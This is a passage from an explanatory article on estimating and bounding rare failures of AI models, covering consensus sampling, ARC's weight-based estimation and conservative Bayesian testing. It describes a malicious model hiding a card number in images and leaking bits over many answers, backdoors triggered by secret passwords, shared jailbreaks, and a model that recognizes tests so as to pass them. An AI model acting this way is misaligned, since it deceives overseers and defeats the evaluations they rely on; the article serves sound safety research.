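4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

For any set of unsafe answers, the probability that the algorithm gives one is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. Suppose two of three models write a certain insecure program once in a billion times, and a malicious third model writes it half the time. In each round, the program comes up with a probability of about 1 in 6, the average for all three models. The algorithm then accepts it with a probability equal to the average for the two safest models, one in a billion, divided by the average for all three, which is about 6 in a billion. The chance that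 the algorithm outputs the program is therefore about one in a billion per round. The malicious model makes the program come up far more often, but it lowers the probability of acceptance by the same factor.

A user who wants fewer refusals to answer has to accept a larger R. If more than half of the models are safe, the probability of getting no answer is at most

(1 − overlap/s)^R

With three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 20%, this is 0.9^R. Keeping it below 1% requires R = 44, which also multiplies the limit on unsafe answers by 44.

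This makes consensus sampling a poor way to reduce testing. With R = 44, a guaranteed failure rate of one in a million requires the two safe models to have an average failure rate below one in 44 million. Showing that by direct sampling takes about 132 million trials without a failure, while testing the combined system directly takes 3 million. The method is more valuable for failures that tests can't find, such as a response to a secret password or a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The user then has to trust the safe models for some other reason, for example because separate organizations developed them.

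Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. Three sources generated images for 30 prompts, and one source hid a 20-digit card number in each of its images. Choosing a source at random would have given an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never gave one, and with R = 4 it always produced an image. But with only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends up to 12%. The test was also easy because the two honest sources were the same image model, so their output distributions overlapped completely.

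Separately trained language models may overlap very little. Suppose two models give answers with the same content, but each answer has 100 points where either of two phrasings could be used. One model uses the first phrasing 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is 80% for one point, about 4% for all 100, and about 2 in 10 billion for 1,000. With 4% overlap and R = 10, the algorithm could fail to answer up to 80% of the time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of the algorithm that uses the record of failed attempts to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task. Consensus sampling works better for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers, because safe models can give the same answer word for word.

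The assumption that enough models are safe is also hard to check. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more models than the user allowed for, which may be difficult if the models come from independent developers. But some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, and if every model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt, so will the combination. Separately developed models may share failures, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

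Harm can also build up over many answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a malicious model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. With R = 3, that is two bits, so the model could still leak the 67 bits of a card number over 34 answers within this limit.

### Estimating failures from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, wants to calculate an absolute failure rate by analyzing a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could work. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

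ARC's most developed method, cumulant propagation, starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages of the network's internal values, how these values vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It does this without running any inputs through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on small networks with random weights by estimating the probability that an internal value would exceed a threshold. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples. That many samples would usually not include a single such event.

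The method relies on the weights being random, but every model that people use has been trained. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific departures from a bell curve much more important, so the method would need extra information about which ones to track. Depth is a problem even for random networks. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu launched a public contest for better estimates on random networks, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest began with networks with eight hidden layers, and its later rounds are to offer at least $100,000 in prizes.

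Trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand trained models in their collection with up to 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can't analyze how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it solves simple random math problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

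The theory is also unsettled. ARC conjectures that, for any computation with random inputs, some method based on its structure can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on a stronger conjecture, that such a method can always do strictly better. They found strictly better methods for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the stronger conjecture. The original conjecture remains open.

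Even a good estimate of this kind is not an upper limit. The estimate in the three-condition example assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Without assuming independence, the lowest upper limit that follows from the three measurements is one in a million.

An estimate can also be far too low when the analysis misses something. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and a first analysis suggests a failure rate of zero. The estimator then checks 100 inputs, and the network fails on all of them. Under ARC's rules, the estimator may not assume that the other inputs are similar, so its estimate is 100 divided by 2¹⁰⁰. If the network always fails, ARC expects there to be a short explanation for this, but the estimate stays close to zero until someone supplies it.

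Wu and colleagues prove a limit on the error, but only on its average over networks with random weights. By Markov's inequality, at most one random network in 20 has a squared error more than 20 times the average. That could support an upper limit at 95% confidence for a network drawn at random. But a trained model isn't drawn that way, and one that conceals its behavior may be especially unusual.

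Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a further obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. Analyzing a model's weights would be hopeless if someone scrambled them this way. ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each structure as it forms. It still needs a way to handle real users' prompts and a mathematical definition of good behavior.

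### Combining prior evidence with clean trials

A developer without a proof may still have reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as the record of earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how much a claim of very high reliability depends on such evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) assesses self-driving cars with conservative Bayesian inference, a method for using prior evidence without exaggerating it. Demonstrating the cars' safety by road testing alone would require an infeasible number of miles.

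An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify that much detail, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. In the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favorable prior consistent with them.

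Suppose an assessor wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million conversations. Before testing, they are 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million, and they have no view about the remaining 10%. The least favorable distribution puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10 million, because any lower rate would make clean trials more likely. It puts the 10% just above one in a million, because a bad model with that rate is the hardest to expose. If θ is the prior confidence, a the lower rate and t the threshold, the confidence after n clean trials is at least

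θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n]

With these numbers, the assessor reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean trials, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. If the prior belief is justified, this 95% is the probability that the model meets the threshold, which an ordinary confidence level is not.

The obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior belief. The table shows how many clean trials the assessor needs for different values of θ.

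| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence and runs 10,000 clean trials ends with 90.08%, so almost all of the final confidence predated the test. If the prior evidence justified only 50%, then 830,000 clean trials support 68% confidence, not 95%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, likewise find that prior knowledge helps substantially if a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

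The assessor also needs prior confidence in a rate well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the assessor is 90% confident only that the rate is below it. The least favorable distribution consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability just below the threshold and 10% just above it. Clean trials are almost equally likely at both rates, so no realistic number of them raises the confidence above 90%.

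AI developers may have better prior evidence than the engineers Littlewood and Strigini wrote about, because a popular model handles billions of messages a day. If ten earlier models each failed less than once in 10 million conversations, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would give the next one a 92% chance of doing the same. About 610,000 clean trials would then raise the confidence to 95%. But this calculation assumes that the grader would have caught the earlier models' failures and that the new model resembles the old ones. If the new model can recognize tests and the old ones couldn't, a bad model may pass as many trials as a good one, and the confidence should stay at 92% however many trials the developer runs.
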